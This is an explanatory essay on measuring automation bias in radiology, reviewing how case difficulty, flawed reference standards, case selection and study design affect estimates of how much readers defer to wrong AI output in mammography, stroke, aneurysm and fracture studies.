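The cases that an AI misses can sound harder than they are for human readers. *Enhancing Radiologist Efficiency with AI* (Cotena, Ayobi and colleagues, 2024) tested software that looks for aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, on CT scans. The software missed 2 of 35 dissections. Both patients had an intramural haematoma (blood within the artery's wall), and one also had a graft or stent. Three radiologists read all 95 scans in the study unaided and made five errors in total. Three of these were the same false alarm on a scan that the software got right,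 so at most two were on the scans that the software missed. The radiologists therefore found the dissection in at least four of their six unaided readings of those two scans.

### AI errors on cases that readers find easy

The overlap looks much weaker for false alarms. In the stroke study, the AI marked a lesion in 175 of the 363 patients who had not had a stroke. The radiology reports were wrong about only 1.4% of those 363 patients, or about five people, so the radiologists must have read at least 170 of the AI's 175 false alarms correctly.

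In the UCLA data, radiologists working alone wrongly recalled 6.7% of women without cancer, or about 1,800 women. The AI raised 3,625 false alarms in its elevated category and another 7,365 in its intermediate category. Even if every false recall had matched an AI false alarm, the radiologists would have shared at most half of the AI's false alarms in the elevated category and at most 16% of those in both categories combined.

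Many of these errors have causes that a trained reader recognises. In the stroke study, 40% of the AI's false marks were artefacts at the edge of the brain, where tissue meets bone or air. These rarely persuaded readers. Of the 19 false marks that turned a reader's correct answer into a wrong one, the largest group (seven) lay in the internal capsule, where normal tissue looks bright and small strokes are common. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, a study of bleeding in the skull on 3,902 scans, describes the AIs' false alarms as "often easily dismissible by human readers".

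An AI can also miss disease that readers find obvious, particularly in patients unlike those in its training data. *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* tested software on children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a condition that makes bones brittle and often misshapen. At least five radiologists contradicted the AI on 86 occasions, and they were right on 76. In 52 of those 76, the AI had missed a fracture. The count leaves out fractures that both missed, so it can't be used to calculate a correlation, but the AI did make many errors that most of the radiologists did not share.

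Unfamiliar equipment may also cause AI errors, and there is no particular reason to expect those errors to fall on the scans that local radiologists find hard. In *Assistive AI in Lung Cancer Screening*, Kiraly, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) tested one AI on American and Japanese CT scans. On the American set it beat the average unaided radiologist, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 against 0.70. On the Japanese set it did worse than the radiologists, with 0.88 against 0.93. Its developers had trained it only on North American scans, and the Japanese set included devices and image-processing settings that were new to it. The Japanese patients also had more part-solid nodules, which often grow slowly, so Kiraly and colleagues can't say how much of the shortfall came from the equipment. These averages also don't show which scans the AI got wrong.

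One small study found no overlap beyond chance. *Comparing Radiologists' and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* used 30 mammograms. The AI did poorly on seven, most readers got six wrong, and only one mammogram was in both groups. If the errors were independent, the overlap would average 1.4 mammograms. But 30 cases are far too few to establish independence. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital should accept an AI only if shared errors are no more than 1.2 times as common as they would be if errors were independent. They calculate that even an AI with independent errors would pass only 3% of audits of 1,000 cases and 60% of audits of 20,000.

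Errors on easy cases weaken the confounding or even reverse it, as in the earlier example of the AI that mistook surgical clips for disease. One reader study can contain confounding in both directions, since an AI may miss subtle disease and also flag obvious artefacts as disease. Pooling these errors would hide the difference between them, so investigators need to report misses and false alarms separately.

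### When the reference standard is wrong

The reference standard can itself be wrong, as the expert panel may have been on some of the ultrasound images. Suppose a panel labels 1,000 scans and gets 20 wrong, and the AI reads all 20 correctly but misreads 50 others. The study will record 70 AI errors, 20 of them false. Now suppose that readers working alone are right 90% of the time on every scan, so no scan is harder than any other. They will score only 10% on the 20 mislabelled scans, because their correct answers are counted as wrong. Their measured accuracy will be 67% on the 70 scans where the AI is recorded as wrong and 90% on the rest, so the labelling errors alone produce an unaided gap of 23 points.

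An unaided arm does not fully solve this problem. If the AI persuades a reader to give the true answer on a mislabelled scan, the study scores her answer as wrong and records a same-case loss, although she has improved. When the available evidence cannot settle the diagnosis, the panel's verdict is close to chance, and a reader who sides with the AI against the panel may be no less correct than one who agrees with the panel.

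Bad labels can also hide an overlap. If the panel sees only the same images as the readers, it may make the same mistakes. The study will then count the readers' errors as correct and the AI's correct answers as errors. In the study of bleeding in the skull, investigators checked only the 385 scans on which at least one of the two radiologists or three AIs had reported a bleed. They assumed the other 3,517 were normal, so they counted any bleed that all five missed as five correct answers.

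Biopsies and follow-up are better evidence of the correct diagnosis than a panel's opinion of an image. Cino and colleagues could trace the source of the label for 254 of their 823 difficult images, and a laboratory had examined tissue in 245 of those. Bad labels are therefore unlikely to explain the dermatologists' low scores, although the researchers could not trace the other 569 labels.

Follow-up also has limits, because it must end at some point. Kiraly and colleagues describe a case that the readers called suspicious and the AI called negative. The patient had no cancer diagnosis within two years, so the AI was counted as right and the readers as wrong. When a radiologist looked again, the nodules appeared to be a slow-growing cancer that doctors were monitoring. Limited follow-up can also make the AI look wrong. In the Norwegian review, an AI marked a spot on a 2019 mammogram where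 the reviewing radiologists could see nothing, and doctors found cancer there in 2021. A rule that counts only cancers found within a year, like the one at UCLA, could treat such a mark as a false alarm.

Some investigators avoid uncertain labels by removing doubtful cases. Cotena and colleagues dropped five of their 100 scans because readers had marked them indeterminate. The panel judged all five negative. Removing such cases leaves fewer uncertain labels, but it also removes the scans that people and software seem most likely to both misread.

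### How the choice of cases changes the overlap

Investigators often add AI errors to a test set, since a good AI makes too few for a useful comparison. Solomon and colleagues chose images by hand so that the AI would be wrong on a third of them. If they had drawn the extra AI-wrong cases at random from all the AI's errors, the unaided gap would have stayed the same on average, because accuracy is calculated separately within each group, whatever its size. The proportion of cases that both the AI and the readers get wrong would still have risen, and the covariance would have changed. Choosing by hand can also change the gap if investigators prefer errors that look striking or cases that look subtle.

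Adding cases that are hard for people instead lowers unaided accuracy across the whole set, including where the AI is right. Kiraly and colleagues did this by favouring cases that had already misled clinicians: cancers that had originally received less urgent follow-up and harmless nodules that had received more urgent follow-up. If enough of the set is hard, the gap in unaided accuracy between cases the AI gets right and cases it gets wrong can disappear. In the earlier example of 80 easy and 20 hard cases, using only the 20 hard ones would leave unaided accuracy at 60% whether the AI was right or wrong.

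The stroke study shows how much case selection can matter. The radiology reports caught 98.4% of strokes among all the patients but only 80.1% of the 170 in the reader study, while the AI's figure fell only slightly, from 96.0% to 94.1%. The AI's stability is partly a result of the sampling, because the investigators deliberately chose cases so that its accuracy would match its accuracy in the full cohort, yet they cite that stability as evidence that the AI is robust on difficult cases. The drop for the reports is also too large for the random draw they describe. The reports had missed 38 of the 932 challenging strokes, so 130 drawn at random should have included about five of those misses, but 80.1% implies about 34 among the 170. Unless that figure is a mistake, the set over-represents strokes that radiologists missed and the AI mostly caught, and it will make the two look more complementary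 than they are in the hospital.

Van Winkel and colleagues selected for disagreement by including a cancer that the AI had missed only if at least one earlier reader had spotted it. This excluded every cancer that the AI and all the earlier readers had missed. But because one reader was enough, most of the others may still have missed the same cancer as the AI.

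## Studies that also read the same cases without AI

Few investigators have reported how readers performed both with and without AI on the cases the AI got wrong. A British group did so in 2004, but only because its first result was much worse than it expected.

### A control group added afterwards

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) sought to estimate how often readers miss a cancer that prompting software has also missed. They needed this figure for models like the one with easy and difficult cancers described earlier. In a previous British trial, 50 readers had read 180 cases with and without a tool called R2 ImageChecker, and the organisers had found no significant effect on average sensitivity or specificity. But the tool had missed only about 16 of the trial's 60 cancers, too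 few for this estimate.

So they put together a new set of 60 mammograms, 30 of them with cancer. Among the cancer cases, the tool had placed a prompt on the cancer in 10 ("correctly marked"), only elsewhere in 11, and nowhere in 9 ("unmarked"). All the errors were natural. Otherwise they tried to make the set look like the ones in the trial, because readers might have used the tool differently if they noticed it had become much worse.

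In Study 1, 20 readers who had taken part in the trial read the new set once, with the prompts. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, whereas readers in the trial had recalled 76% with the tool's help. All 20 readers missed the same two unmarked cancers. Alberdi and colleagues thought that the tool's errors might have misled the readers, but they could not rule out that the cancers were very hard to see, or even invisible. So they ran Study 2, in which 19 other readers read the same films without prompts.

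| Mammograms | Cases | Correct without prompts | Correct with prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 10 | 90% | 81% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 11 | 66% | 53% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 9 | 46% | 21% |
| Normal, with false prompts | 12 | 87% | 92% |
| Normal, unmarked | 18 | 88% | 94% |

Both explanations were partly right. The readers in Study 2 recalled 68% of the cancers, significantly more than the 52% in Study 1 but fewer than the roughly 80% usual in practice.

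With prompts, readers did 60 points worse on the unmarked cancers than on the correctly marked ones. Without prompts, they did 44 points worse on the same two groups, so almost three quarters of the aided gap would have been there if nobody had switched the tool on. The same-case loss on the unmarked cancers was 25 points. These two figures add up to more than 60 because readers also did 9 points worse with prompts on the cancers that the tool had marked correctly:

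60 = 44 (unaided gap) + 25 (same-case loss) − 9 (change on correctly marked cancers)

For the cancers marked only in the wrong place, the aided gap was 28 points, the sum of 24, 13 and the same −9. The 9-point drop was not statistically significant, but it gives some reason to doubt that the tool did harm only through its errors, because it occurred on cancers that the tool got right.

Alberdi and colleagues also asked six of the most senior readers from Study 2 to judge the difficulty of the 30 cancers. The judges looked at the cases again, this time knowing where each cancer was, and estimated how many readers would recall it. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.84 with the number of readers who had recalled each cancer in Study 2. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent judges, because these judges had been among those readers and could look up their own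 decisions.

Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, based on the judges' evidence. Four were unmarked and two were marked in the wrong place. When Alberdi and colleagues excluded these six, readers in Study 1 recalled 33% of the remaining unmarked cancers and readers in Study 2 recalled 54%. The same-case loss shrank only from 25 percentage points to 21, so the invisible cancers did not produce it.

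Calculated from the published percentages, the recall rate for the six cancers was about 44% among readers without prompts and about 19% among readers with them. Readers without prompts recalled normal cases only about 12% of the time, and they should not have recalled the cancers much more often than that if the cancers really were invisible. The judges may have been wrong about some of them. Readers may also have recalled these women for some other feature of the film. In *CAD in mammography*, a later analysis of 45 cancers from the original trial, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2008) found that about 13.5% of the recalls were for features other than the cancer. Some of the "correct" decisions that readers lost when they had prompts may therefore have been correct by luck.

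The two groups of readers are the weakest part of the comparison. Alberdi and colleagues could not assign readers at random because they thought of Study 2 only after seeing the results of Study 1. They describe the groups as equivalent, but 12 of the 20 readers in Study 1 were radiologists, compared with 6 of the 19 in Study 2. The trial's organisers had regarded the other readers, mostly radiographers, as less qualified. If they were right, the imbalance should have favoured the Study 1 readers, who had prompts but still did worse. Everyone in Study 1 had also used the tool in the trial, while only 11 of the 19 readers in Study 2 had taken part.

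That experience may have made the loss larger than it would be in a clinic. In the trial's sets, roughly one unmarked mammogram in seven was a cancer. In the new set it was one in three, because the researchers had deliberately added cancers that the tool missed. (They give the tool's specificity on the new set as 27%, similar to the trial, but their own table shows it left 18 of the 30 normal cases unmarked, which is 60%.) Readers who had reasonably learned in the trial to treat an unmarked film as probably normal would have been wrong more often when they did so in the new set. They do not seem to have noticed the change. Of the ten who returned a questionnaire, eight thought the new cases were no harder than the old ones, and five thought the prompts were more useful.

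### Mammograms read alone, then with AI

More than twenty years later, another British group ran a similar comparison with modern AI, but used the same readers in both arms. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) asked ten readers from the National Health Service's breast screening programme to read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. The readers first worked without AI, then read the same mammograms six weeks later with a commercial product made by Lunit. The full results appeared in *Radiology* in July 2026.

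The researchers chose many cases for the set that the AI had got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and raised false alarms on 14 of the 20 normal cases.

On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, a same-case loss of 32 points. On the 14 false alarms, their median specificity rose from 21% to 39%, a same-case loss of minus 18 points. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, both changes were statistically significant (p = 0.002 and p = 0.004).

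In the study by Taib and colleagues, the median reader using AI was wrong 61% of the time when the AI missed a cancer and 61% of the time when it raised a false alarm. Without AI, the same readers wrongly recalled 79% of the normal women in the false-alarm cases. They found these cases very hard, and they did better with the AI's wrong output than with none. If the study had included only the round with AI, the obvious conclusion would have been that readers follow the AI's false alarms as readily as its misses.

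The comparison supports only the conclusion that these readers did even worse alone on these 14 cases, not that false alarms are harmless. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) lists as one of its lessons for radiologists that the readers handled false alarms well and maintained good specificity, but a specificity of 39% is not good.

A false alarm could make a reader less likely to recall a healthy woman if the AI gave it a low score. The product scores each suspicious area from 0 to 100, and the researchers displayed every area that scored 10 or more. AuntMinnie shows a normal mammogram on which the AI had marked three areas, with scores of 35%, 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers marked something for recall on this mammogram without AI, and only two did with it. By the study's definition, the AI was wrong about this woman. But a reader who was already worried about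 a shadow might well have found a score of 35% reassuring, in which case the reader was right because of deferring to the AI.

The readers may also have become less willing to recall women in the second round. This would explain both results, since recalling fewer women raises specificity and lowers sensitivity. Because every reader did the round without AI first, the AI may not have been the cause. The readers might have been more cautious the first time, with an unfamiliar test set and an eye tracker, and more relaxed six weeks later.

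The 32 cases that the AI got right could help check this. If readers were recalling fewer women overall, their sensitivity should also have fallen on the 26 cancers that the AI found, but if they were responding to the AI's output, it should have held steady or risen. The study's abstract, AuntMinnie and Hall give accuracy only for the cases that the AI got wrong, so neither the aided gap nor the unaided gap can be calculated.

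The eye tracking provides some indirect evidence. Taib and colleagues, whom Hall quotes, say that readers' gaze changed only when the AI was wrong. A general change of mood between the two rounds should presumably have affected how they looked at all the mammograms. But the changes were tiny, and with only six correctly cleared normal cases, the researchers could easily have missed a change of the same size in those cases. They call the work a pilot study and ask others to use it mainly to design better studies.

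### Aneurysms and broken arms

Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, avoided the problem of order. Nine radiologists checked the same 20 brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery) in two sessions at least four weeks apart. Each reader had the AI for half of the scans in the first session and for the other half in the second, so anything that made readers stricter in the second session would have affected readings both with and without AI.

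The AI had marked a normal piece of artery as an aneurysm on ten of the scans. Readers rated these spots as certainly clear in 56 of 90 readings (62%) without AI and in 40 of 90 (44%) with it. If we count any doubt as an error, readers were wrong in 56% of readings with AI, but they were also wrong in 38% without it.

The 18-point loss came entirely from the less experienced readers. Among trainees with up to a year of neuroradiology, the share of "certainly clear" ratings fell from 63% to 23%. Among qualified radiologists it fell from 60% to 47%, which could easily be chance, and among specialists in neuroradiology it stayed at 63%. The trainees also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with AI and 9 times without. Each group had only three readers, so one suggestible trainee could account for much of the change among trainees.

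Readers' experience might also explain why Kim and colleagues found that false alarms raised suspicion while Taib and colleagues found the opposite. The mammogram readers had a median of 14 years' experience. The two studies also prepared their readers differently. Kim and colleagues first showed theirs five examples in which the AI was right, to build trust, and told them to look at the AI's marks before the scan.

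In most of the readings where suspicion rose, the reader had been sure without AI that the artery was clear. This conflicts with the idea that readers defer only when in doubt, as the arithmetic on combining evidence suggested they should. The scale partly explains this, since a rating of "certainly clear" can only go up. Some of the trainees may also have been sure only because they had not noticed the spot. Two radiologists said that, for legal reasons, they would feel obliged to recommend another scan after an alarm even if they did not believe the AI. Their recommendations would then match the AI's output although their opinions had not changed, so a study that scored only recommendations would overstate how much the AI changes readers' opinions.

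In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025), readers answered without AI and then with it in one sitting. The researchers recruited 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers online and gave each three X-ray examinations of the arm or hand from a pool of 21. Participants first said whether each image was abnormal. They then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and could change their answer. After going through all the images in an examination, they saw the AI's diagnosis and its confidence as a percentage, and answered again. The AI was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations.

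| | Before AI | After heatmap | After diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

Before seeing any AI output, participants scored 13 points lower on the examinations the AI got right than on those it got wrong. After seeing it, they scored 5 points higher on the ones it got right. Someone who saw only the final answers might have concluded from this small gap that the AI had hardly any influence. But participants had gained 13 points where the AI was right and lost 5 where it was wrong, a shift of 18 points in the gap. Differences in case difficulty, which usually exaggerate the AI's effect, hid most of it here.

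The loss of 5 points is uncertain, though. It averages the nine examinations that the AI got wrong, weighting each equally. If we weight each decision equally instead, and correct an apparent misprint in the table (225 decisions where the other figures imply 255), accuracy fell from 58.0% to 56.5%. Rainey and colleagues found a statistically significant change only where the AI was right. Students lost 9.6 points and qualified radiographers lost 4.3.

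Participants also gave their first answers one image at a time and their last after seeing every view of the limb, so the AI's diagnosis was not the only thing that changed between the two. Rainey and colleagues collected another set of answers after participants had seen all the views but before they saw the diagnosis. Those answers would have been the right baseline, but the researchers left them out of the analysis. Accuracy was also low throughout for a yes-or-no question, probably in part because 43% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

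### Separate groups, two rounds or one sitting

| Study | Design | AI error | Correct alone | Correct with AI | Same-case loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alberdi and colleagues, 2004 | Separate groups | Unmarked cancers | 46% | 21% | 25 |
| | | Wrongly marked cancers | 66% | 53% | 13 |
| | | False prompts | 87% | 92% | −5 |
| Taib and colleagues | Same readers, alone first | Missed cancers | 71% | 39% | 32 |
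| | | False alarms | 21% | 39% | −18 |
| Kim and colleagues | Same readers, balanced order | False alarms | 62% | 44% | 18 |
| Rainey and colleagues | Answer first | Both kinds | 62% | 58% | 5 |

The losses range from 32 points to minus 18. The chest X-ray study by Solomon and colleagues, described earlier, would add a slightly negative one. The studies differ in readers, images and software, but some of the spread probably arises because their designs measure slightly different things.

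Separate groups have the advantage that nobody sees a case twice, but any difference between the groups looks like an effect of the AI. Readers vary a lot. In Study 1 the best reader recalled 70% of the cancers and the worst 27%, and in Study 2 the range was 50% to 87%. With about 20 readers in each group, this variation is too small to explain a 16-point difference in average sensitivity by chance. A systematic difference between the groups could still explain it, and only random assignment protects against that.

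If the same readers do both arms, differences in their skill don't affect the comparison, but memory becomes a problem. A reader who remembers a case may repeat her earlier answer. If readers did this on a tenth of the cases, a true same-case loss of 20 points would show up as 18, making the AI look less influential than it is. Remembering the AI's output is worse, because a reader who recalls the prompt she saw on a mammogram weeks earlier is no longer reading it unaided.

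The washout is supposed to prevent both. It lasted at least one week in the British trial, at least four in the aneurysm study and six in the study by Taib and colleagues. The length needed must depend on the cases, since 20 brain scans are presumably easier to remember than the 750 fetal ultrasound images in the study we began with, and a strange-looking scan is easier to remember than an ordinary one.

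Taib and colleagues put the unaided round first, so the AI's output could not influence the unaided readings. But anything else that changes between rounds can still bias the comparison. If readers' recall rate drops by 5 percentage points in any second round, a study that always puts the AI second will add those 5 points to the measured loss on cancers the AI missed. If half of the readers start with the AI instead, the 5-point errors run in opposite directions for the two groups and average out. However, the readers who start with the AI can then remember its output during their unaided round, so the study relies more on the washout period to make them forget it.

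Experts also often disagree with themselves when they read the same case twice. Alberdi and colleagues went through the data from the original trial and found that readers had changed their decision between the two rounds about 28% of the time, although average accuracy was the same. In a study with two rounds, then, we cannot take an individual reader who was right alone and wrong with the AI as an example of deference. We have to measure deference as an average over many readings.

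The answer-first design removes most of this noise, because the reader gives both answers within a few minutes of looking at the same image. It also comes closest to the definition of deference, since it records the reader's own answer and then whether she drops it. But asking for a first answer influences the second. Readers who have committed to an answer may be reluctant to back down, and Rainey and colleagues suggest that qualified radiographers, who trusted the AI less than students did, may have been anchored to their first decision. The radiographers said that the AI's diagnosis had changed their mind 19% of the time, against 33% for students. On the other hand, repeatedly asking readers whether they would like to change their answer more or less invites them to do it.

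An answer-first study also cannot show whether the AI's presence makes readers search less carefully, because they finish searching before it appears. Its results are therefore a poor guide to software that shows its marks from the start. They would better predict what happens if hospitals adopt Pesapane's recommendation, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, that trainees form their own reading before opening the AI's output.

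### What is left when difficulty is gone

Both arms contain the same cases, so the same-case loss cannot come from the AI-wrong cases being harder than the others. But deference may not explain all of it, because readers who have a tool may also search less thoroughly and never see the cancer, or require stronger evidence before recalling any patient.

The table from the 2004 study suggests that much of the loss occurred because readers were stricter about recalling women when they had prompts. They recalled fewer women in all five rows, including the normal cases with false prompts and the cancers with correct prompts. Readers who deferred to the prompts should have recalled more women in those two rows.

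We can check roughly how much a stricter threshold would explain. A standard model assumes that a reader feels some degree of suspicion about every case, that suspicion follows a bell curve within each row of the table, and that she recalls every patient above a certain cut-off. We start from the recall rates without prompts and raise the cut-off by 0.35 standard deviations, a value chosen to fit the data. The model then predicts that readers with prompts will recall 82% of the correctly marked cancers (the actual figure was 81%), 52% of the wrongly marked ones (actual 53%), and 7% and 6% of the two groups of normal cases (actual 8% and 6%). For the unmarked cancers, however, it predicts 33%, and readers recalled only 21%.

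A stricter threshold could explain about 13 of the 25 points of same-case loss on the unmarked cancers, leaving 12 unexplained. The model is crude and the numbers of cases are small, so I would not put much weight on the exact split. The calculation also doesn't show why the readers were stricter. The tool might have made them stricter, for example because they had grown used to dismissing its many false prompts. Or the readers in Study 1 might have been stricter to begin with, since the groups were separate.

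The same calculation gives a similar result for the data from Taib and colleagues. A change in threshold large enough to cut the recall of false alarms from 79% to 61% would also cut sensitivity on the missed cancers from 71% to about 51%, but sensitivity actually fell to 39%. The remaining 12 points amount to fewer than two of the 14 cancers for the median reader, so they are weak support for any theory.

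The original British trial provides better evidence against a pure change in threshold. The same 50 readers read the same cases with and without AI, in random order. For their 2008 paper, Alberdi and colleagues compared everything readers had marked on their paper forms as worth noting with the exact position of each cancer. They looked at 82 cancerous features in the 45 cancers that at least one reader had failed to recall.

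With the tool, readers were 2.0 percentage points more likely to mark a correctly prompted feature as suspicious and 3.7 points less likely to mark one that had no correct prompt. Both effects were statistically significant. A stricter threshold would have lowered both figures, and a laxer one would have raised both. These readers were therefore responding to individual prompts, and the two effects had nearly cancelled out in the trial's averages. Their response to a missing prompt was much smaller than the 25 points in the 2004 study, perhaps because the trial used a more ordinary mix of cases. (The two figures are not strictly comparable, since one counts features and the other counts women.)

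It is harder to say whether the readers overlooked the unprompted cancers or saw and dismissed them. Alberdi and colleagues had raised both possibilities in 2004. Their later data slightly favour overlooking, because the chance that a reader marked an unprompted feature at all, even as harmless, fell by 4.7 percentage points. If readers had noticed these features as often as before but judged them less suspicious, they might have kept marking them, but with lower scores. However, readers didn't have to record everything they dismissed, so the fall doesn't rule out dismissal.

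Eye tracking ought to help separate case difficulty from deference. Pesapane believes it has already done so for Taib and colleagues' readers, whose visual search, he says, "contracted" when the AI gave a reassuring output. Fixations (pauses of the eye) fell from 0.47 per second without AI to 0.44 with it, or from about 14 to 13 over half a minute. The pauses also became shorter, from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds, although the researchers' abstract reports this for the AI's false alarms and AuntMinnie reports it for the AI's missed cancers. One fewer pause seems very unlikely to have made readers miss an extra third of the cancers, unless that pause would have landed on the tumour.

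Searching less doesn't necessarily make readers less accurate. With AI, radiologists in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025) spent less time on most of the breast and more on the suspicious areas, and their accuracy improved. The aneurysm readers cut their average time per scan from 179 to 136 seconds while finding more of the aneurysms. But both results combine all the cases, and searching less could help when the AI marks the right spot and hurt when it doesn't.

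Gaze time averaged over the whole image doesn't show whether a reader overlooked a cancer or saw it and dismissed it. To distinguish the two, researchers would need to report how long each reader looked at the tumour itself, with and without AI, because a reader who never looked at it cannot have dismissed it on the AI's advice.

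## Matching and statistical adjustment for case difficulty

Researchers who have only aided readings can't calculate the same-case loss, but they can try to compare cases of similar difficulty. If readers score 52% on the cases an AI got wrong and 86% on equally hard cases it got right, difficulty doesn't explain the difference. This comparison requires a measure of how hard each case is, and no measure captures difficulty completely.

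### Ways to measure difficulty

The most direct measure of case difficulty is the share of unaided readers who get the case wrong. *Controlling item difficulty for automatic vocabulary question generation*, a study of language tests, notes that test theory defines difficulty by how likely people are to answer correctly, not by how hard the question feels or how much effort it takes. By this definition, a scan that takes ten minutes to read is easy if nearly everyone gets it right, though a tired radiologist might still want the AI's opinion on it.

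This measure also depends on who the readers are, since trainees will make almost any set of scans look hard. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* handles this with a Rasch model, in which the log odds of a correct answer equal the reader's skill minus the image's difficulty. The model estimates both at once, so an image doesn't look hard merely because weak readers read it. But it assumes that images have the same order of difficulty for everyone.

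Few studies have enough readers to measure difficulty precisely in this way. Hou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy*, asked 32 ear, nose and throat clinicians to judge the cause of patients' hoarseness from voice recordings and basic patient information. The median number of readers per patient was four. If half of all clinicians would misdiagnose a patient, there is a one-in-eight chance that four readers will all be right or all be wrong, making the case look either easy or impossible.

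Expert ratings of case difficulty do not require an unaided arm. In the 2004 control experiment, senior readers' ratings of the mammograms came close to the real error rates, although these readers knew where the cancers were. Ratings from a study's own readers are riskier if the AI is on while they rate. If its display can change a rating, adjusting for that rating may remove part of the AI's effect. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians rated difficulty on a four-point scale. The average differed only slightly between conditions, at 1.17 without AI, 1.20 with it, and 1.27 with a version that withheld some of its predictions.

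Disagreement between readers can measure case difficulty without a reference standard, which helps when the truth is uncertain. However, a case that everyone gets wrong produces as little disagreement as one that everyone gets right. The dermatologists in the study by Cino and colleagues disagreed more on the images that the AIs had misclassified, but they recognised none of the basal cell carcinomas (a common skin cancer) among those images. The more dermatologists made the same mistake on an image, the easier it would have looked by this measure.

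Investigators can also estimate difficulty from a property of the disease, such as the size or visibility of a tumour. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the 8 cancers that the AI missed averaged 10.4 mm, against 15.7 mm for all 95. The 15 cancers missed by at least one of five radiologists averaged 16.2 mm, so size did not indicate which cancers these radiologists found hard. Lobular cancers, which often spread without forming a distinct lump, made up 6 of those 15 but only 16% of the set. Matching on size would have treated the AI's misses as difficult for people without evidence that they were.

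### Comparing cases within difficulty bands

The earlier example had 80 easy and 20 hard cases, and the AI got 4 of the easy ones and 8 of the hard ones wrong. Suppose that readers with AI score as follows:

| Aided accuracy | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 97% (76 cases) | 80% (12 cases) | 94.7% (88 cases) |
| AI wrong | 85% (4 cases) | 35% (8 cases) | 51.7% (12 cases) |
| Gap | 12 points | 45 points | 43 points |

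We match each AI-wrong case with an AI-right case from the same difficulty band. This gives 4 easy and 8 hard AI-right cases, on which readers average 85.7%. The gap falls from 43 points to 34. The other 9 points arose because most of the AI-right cases were easy before matching.

Stratification uses all the cases. We calculate the gap in each band and then average the two, with weights that depend on the question. To measure how much the AI's actual errors matter, we weight the bands by where those errors fell, a third easy and two thirds hard, and get 34 points again. To estimate what would happen if errors fell on cases at random, we weight by each band's share of the whole set and get about 19 points.

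Both figures are advice effects, so neither measures how readers would have done alone. If unaided readers score 95% on the easy cases and 60% on the hard ones, as before, then 14 of the 34 points are the gain that correct output would have produced, and the other 20 are the same-case loss.

Regression does the same job with an equation. The usual choice is a logistic model, which predicts the log odds of a correct answer:

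log odds = a + b × (AI wrong) + c × (hard) + d × (AI wrong × hard)

The terms in brackets are 1 if true and 0 if false, so b is the effect of wrong output on easy cases and b + d is its effect on hard ones. With a finer measure, the researcher can enter difficulty as a number instead of a band, and the model then uses information from cases of similar difficulty.

Effects that are similar on the odds scale can still differ in ways that matter to patients. Wrong output divides the odds of a correct answer by 5.7 on the easy cases above and by 7.4 on the hard ones. A small study would probably find no significant interaction with difficulty, even though the effect in percentage points is almost four times as large on the hard cases.

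All three methods work only as well as the difficulty score. Suppose the labels "easy" and "hard" are wrong for a random quarter of the cases. The group labelled hard then contains 20 easy cases and 15 hard ones, and most of the hard cases in it that the AI misread are still grouped with easy cases that it read correctly. Stratifying by these faulty labels reduces the unaided gap only from 18.6 points to 16, and in an aided study we would mistake the remaining 16 points for the AI's influence.

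A study with an unaided arm can test whether the adjustment worked. If it did, readers without AI should do as well on the cases the AI got wrong as on the cases it got right. Solomon and colleagues labelled half of their chest X-rays easy and half hard, and included the label in their statistical model. Their physicians without AI did 21 points worse on the images the AI got wrong. The paper doesn't make clear whether that figure comes from the adjusted model. If it does, the labels did not remove the gap, although the study was small.

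The easiest and hardest bands also tend to allow few comparisons between correct and incorrect AI outputs, because a good AI makes few errors on the easiest cases and may be right on almost none of the hardest. Matching has to drop cases that have no partner, so its result describes only cases of intermediate difficulty. A regression model will still produce an estimate for the extremes, but by extrapolating where there is hardly any data.

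### Skilled readers and hard cancers

Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, re-examined data from the original British mammography trial of 50 readers and 180 cases, which had found no significant average effect of the computer aid. They suspected that the aid had helped some readings and harmed others.

Each of the 60 cancers had a difficulty score, the share of readers who missed it when they had no prompts. Eighteen cancers scored 0 because every reader recalled them, and the average score was 0.24. Each reader also had a skill score, calculated as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 when reading without prompts. Someone who recalled women at random would score 0 and a perfect reader would score 1. The 50 readers ranged from 0.37 to 0.76.

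They then fitted two logistic models, one to the readings with prompts and one to those without. Each model predicted how likely a reader of a given skill was to recall a cancer of a given difficulty, and could include squares, cubes and products of the two scores. They selected the terms stepwise, keeping one only if it improved the fit by more than a fixed penalty. They estimated the tool's effect as the difference between the two models' predictions.

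Povyakalo and colleagues used a plot of this effect to divide the readers at a skill of 0.65 and the cancers at a difficulty of 0.5, then checked the raw data. With prompts, the 44 less skilled readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), while the 6 most skilled readers recalled 14.5 points fewer of the 15 harder cancers (3.4 to 25.7). These differences amount to about 32 extra recalls in 1,977 readings and about 13 fewer in 89.

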